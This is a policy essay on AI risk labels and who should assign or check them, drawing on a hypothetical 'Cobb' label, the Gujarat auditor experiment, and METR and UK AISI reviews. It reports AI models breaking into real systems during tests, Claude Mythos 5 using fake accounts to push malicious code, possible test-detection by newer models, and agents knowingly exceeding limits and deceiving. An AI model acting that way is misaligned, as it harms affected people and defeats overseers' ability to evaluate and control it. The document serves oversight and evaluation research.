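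Vagueness is the harder problem because a developer with precise labels gives its critics more to quote than a developer with no levels at all, such as xAI. The rules could therefore reward whoever promises least. Auditors can offset this by counting a missing definition against the developer, and lawmakers can set a minimum, as the EU's Code does by requiring measurable tiers.

### One model, labelled twice

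Cobb broke into 17 of 20 systems, but its developer had raised the mark for Critical from ten to 18. The published label reads:

> We are treating Cobb as High in cybersecurity. Our safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and we consider the overall risk low.

Each statement may be true under the developer's current rules, but the label doesn't show that the threshold has changed. Under the seven rules, the developer would have kept the threshold for Critical at ten systems and added a new level, Extreme, at 18. All the details below are invented.

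| Part of the label | Cobb, under the seven rules |
|---|---|
| Capability | Critical (version 2), a firm finding. Cobb broke into 17 of 20 systems without human help, in at most five attempts of 48 hours each. Critical starts at 10 and Extreme at 18. |
| Safeguards | The full Critical standard, in place since 3 March. Outside testers spent six weeks on the block against attacks and found two ways past it, both now closed. Forty vetted security firms are exempt from the block. |
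| Remaining risk | Low: a 0.1% to 1% chance, over six months, that Cobb contributes to an attack causing at least $1 billion in damage. We expect testers to find two to five more ways past the block in the next three months. |
| Consequence, fixed on 10 January before testing | Critical: no general release until outside testers have spent six weeks on the safeguards. Extreme: no use inside the company either, until the board approves new security controls. |
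| Change since the last version | We added Extreme on 10 January because Barrow had reached our top level. No model's label changed. Barrow (14 of 20) is Critical under both versions. |
| Our record | Of our last six large models, three were below High, one was High and two were Critical. We released five. |
| Disagreement | Our safety committee recommended eight weeks of outside testing. Management approved six. |
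| This label lapses | After six months, or sooner if anyone steals a copy of Cobb or finds a way past the block that we can't close within a week. |

The headline would be "Critical capability, low remaining risk". Readers who continue past it learn that Cobb was one system short of Extreme and that management ended the testing early. However the label is worded, they still have to trust the developer's choice of the 20 systems and its account of the results unless an outsider checks both.

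## Who should assign or check the label

Anyone who chooses a rater, pays it or controls what it sees may be able to influence the rating, whether the rater is the developer that assigns the label or an outsider that checks it. There are four main arrangements for assigning or checking labels.

| Who rates | Who can put pressure on the rater | What the rater can see |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Its own managers, who may have a launch to protect | Everything, including unreleased models |
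| A reviewer that the developer picks and pays | The developer, which can hire someone else next time | Whatever the contract allows |
| A reviewer that a third party assigns and pays | Whoever runs the fund; the developer only by obstructing access | Whatever the fund's rules make developers hand over |
| A public body | Ministers, and developers if they can refuse access | What developers offer, or what the law requires |

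Some outside reviewers fall between two rows. METR, for instance, works by agreement with Anthropic but takes no cash from AI companies.

### What developers miss when they check themselves

A developer can see everything about its own models but still miss incidents if it doesn't search the right records. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of records containing a fourth break-in, and staff noticed those records only in August, while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Preparing files for an outsider was enough to expose the gap, without METR having to find it.

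The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports another gap, in which the filters were off for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed this in its August risk report. But during those months, an outsider who relied on Anthropic's description of its ASL-3 safeguards would have overestimated the protection.

Developers may also describe their own failures too kindly. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic told Congress that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests, and later walked this back. Anthropic's August risk report includes a section in which Claude reviews the assessment of misalignment risk. Claude may catch errors of logic, but readers who doubt that Anthropic's models are trustworthy have little reason to be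 reassured by its review.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay a reviewer comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat requires many polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions, and the plants used to choose and pay the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years.

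The researchers randomly chose about half the plants for the new system and left the rest under the old one. In the new system, they randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom they paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff repeated a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), while re-checks found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report that a plant met a standard when it didn't. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and became more honest only under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people.

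The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, roughly enough to move a typical plant from the 50th to the 42nd percentile. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had reason to act because the reports went to a regulator that could shut them down.

The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment or re-checking mattered most. Re-checking would need to be more frequent for AI. If staff re-check one reading in five, they have an 89% chance of re-checking at least one of an auditor's ten falsified readings. At the same rate, they have only a 49% chance of re-checking at least one of a reviewer's falsified reports on three AI models. With so few models, a second team should probably repeat part of every review.

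The method works best for capability labels. A second team could rerun the tests in which Barrow, the hypothetical model, broke into 14 of 20 systems, and compare the counts. Nobody can repeat a measurement of "low" residual risk in this way, so anyone re-checking that label would have to compare two teams' judgements.

### How Anthropic chooses its reviewers

Anthropic picks its own reviewers, but its policy rules out some obvious conflicts of interest. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must choose reviewers who know how tests for dangerous abilities can mislead and who have reason to be candid. Neither the reviewing organisation, nor the people who do the review, nor anyone above them in the organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people also may not be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone at Anthropic.

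The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice and can request a review that Anthropic did not plan. But the Trust doesn't normally decide the label. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, judge whether the risk assessment is adequate. They need approval from the Trust and the board only if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

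Reviewers receive the report with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must not disclose confidential details but can criticise the company's redactions, its reasoning and its conduct during the review.

An outside review is compulsory only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that outsiders can't judge the conclusion. A model is highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's November declaration was about the company's progress, not a particular model, so it is unclear whether the next report must have an outside review.

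Anthropic has also begun to let evaluators work inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six people, and Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

The consulting firm Accenture will send evaluators too, and Anthropic will pay for their work. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Evaluators who found a serious fault in Claude could hurt both Accenture's client and a tool Accenture depends on. The policy doesn't define "financial interest", and its conflict rules cover reviewers of risk reports, so they may not apply to these evaluators. Anthropic acknowledged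 that money from a shared fund or a government would be better. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it also wrote that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators may see or how they should report.

METR has weaker financial ties, but *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares an office building with some of them. It accepts free use of the companies' models, which is worth a lot of money. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and Anthropic could end the arrangement.

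The point about authority is the strongest, because better staffing or stricter conflict-of-interest rules would not fix the problem. Several of METR's reviews have embarrassed Anthropic, which makes it harder to argue that METR can't be candid.

### What METR found

METR has repeatedly accepted Anthropic's risk rating while rejecting much of the argument for it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February judgement that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was "very low". Anthropic's evidence included a small staff survey in which it had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the report alone. Later evidence, including METR's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, persuaded it that the rating was right.

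In their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues accepted the "low" rating for misalignment, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers should therefore take "low" to mean that the models probably could not cause a catastrophe, not that Anthropic has shown they wouldn't try.

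For that review, METR saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments. But even an unused veto can influence a review, since the reviewer may soften a criticism to make sure the rest is published.

METR had much more access for its November work on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public risk report had put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2", the level that matters for Anthropic's threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public wording was accurate,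 but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3, and only someone who had seen the private figures could have caught this softening.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the most informative evidence to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers still have to trust its verdict much as they had to trust Anthropic's label.

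### What a public body can add

A government tester doesn't depend on the developer for business. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had taken over its hardest simulated company network, without help, in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates High, never took it over. The institute concluded that the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

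This is good evidence that Astra belongs above Sol, from a tester that OpenAI did not hire. It is weaker evidence about where Critical should begin, because the network had no active defenders, the models ran without safeguards, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The confirmation also came three months after OpenAI released Astra, too late to serve as a check on the decision to release it.

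Public bodies make mistakes too. In an earlier test by the institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute made the incident public and has since changed the practice.

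The institute and Anthropic each investigated, and they published their findings together in October. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested. Only improved training would justify a milder label. If Anthropic had been the only investigator, readers might not have known that the question was open.

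### Grades for whole companies

Other outsiders grade companies instead of models, as the Future of Life Institute does in its AI Safety Index. The institute's staff collect the evidence, and its expert panel assigns the grades. In the December 2025 edition, OpenAI and Anthropic had the highest grades of eight companies, and Alibaba Cloud had the lowest, a D−. OpenAI's grade has since fallen from C+ to C.

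The developers don't choose or pay the panel, but the panel depends heavily on what they disclose, so a company can lose marks for secrecy as well as for danger. The institute also campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, and an outside rater with a cause may be inclined to grade harshly, much as a developer may be inclined to grade leniently.

METR tried another method in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR considered whether the agents could cause serious harm and whether they would try. METR (2026) explains in a later progress report that it plotted known incidents on two scales, one for how far an agent had knowingly exceeded its limits and one for how deceptive it had been. This method comes closer to measuring danger than Stelling and colleagues' percentage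 scores, which grade a company's safety framework, because a company can write a good framework without following it.

The weakness of METR's method is that companies took part voluntarily and supplied much of the evidence. A company that kept poor incident records might look safer than one that kept good records. But the method covers several companies over the same month, which makes them easier to compare, and it can include models that no customer has seen.

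Reviews at launch are narrower. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

### Whether the outside raters' scales drift

Outside raters can drift for most of the same reasons as developers. Their staff change, their tests get too easy, and they may want to keep their access. If developers can choose among raters, competition between raters could make the drift worse, as it apparently did for credit ratings when Fitch grew.

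The AI Safety Index could test its marking by having this year's panel grade some of last year's evidence with the dates and company names removed. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C, which is 2.3 to 2.0 on the usual four-point scale. If the current panel gave OpenAI's old file a 2.0, stricter marking would explain the whole fall, while a 2.3 would mean OpenAI's record had worsened. The panel has gone from eight members in December 2025 to seven now, so at least some of the difference could come from who was marking.

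A different problem with METR's reviews is that they start from Anthropic's own words. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined a claim that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". In March 2026 METR (2026) used the same phrase for the more capable Opus 4.6. The risk could have grown between the two reviews without changing the verdict. If Anthropic gradually applied "low" to greater risks, a reviewer who only asks whether "low" is reasonable might do the same.

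METR could write down its own probability before reading Anthropic's rating, so that the rating doesn't influence it, and then publish both. It could also ask a second team to rate an old report and a new one without seeing Anthropic's ratings. If Anthropic had called the risk "very low" in both reports, but the second team put it at 0.1% in the old one and 0.5% in the new one, readers would know that the phrase had come to cover higher probabilities.

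### Who would set the label under the proposals of 2026

None of the main 2026 proposals clearly stops developers from assigning their own labels. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but each company can choose which ones. Amodei's November plan goes further by making outside testing mandatory and letting the government block risky training. The government would need to assess the risk itself to use that power, so its judgement could matter more than the developer's label.

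The strength of that power would depend on the details. Anthropic also drafted a bill for Congress, and the draft leaked. Mowshowitz sets out critics' argument that the bill would override parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a model. Amodei has conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft better.

In September, Amodei compared evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, while Anthropic can dismiss METR. A law could fix this by giving evaluators a right to stay and by taking the choice of evaluator away from the company.

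The Gujarat experiment suggests that developers could keep assigning the first label, since they know the most about their models, but pay into a common fund that assigns the checkers. If the developer chose "low" and the checker chose "moderate", the developer would have to print both in the system card. Money need not be an obstacle, since Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion in outside evaluation over five years, or $200 million a year. At an assumed annual cost of $500,000 per person, that would pay for 400 evaluators, more than ten times METR's staff. Governments would still have to test some dangers themselves, especially those involving weapons, because they hold secret information that private reviewers can't see.
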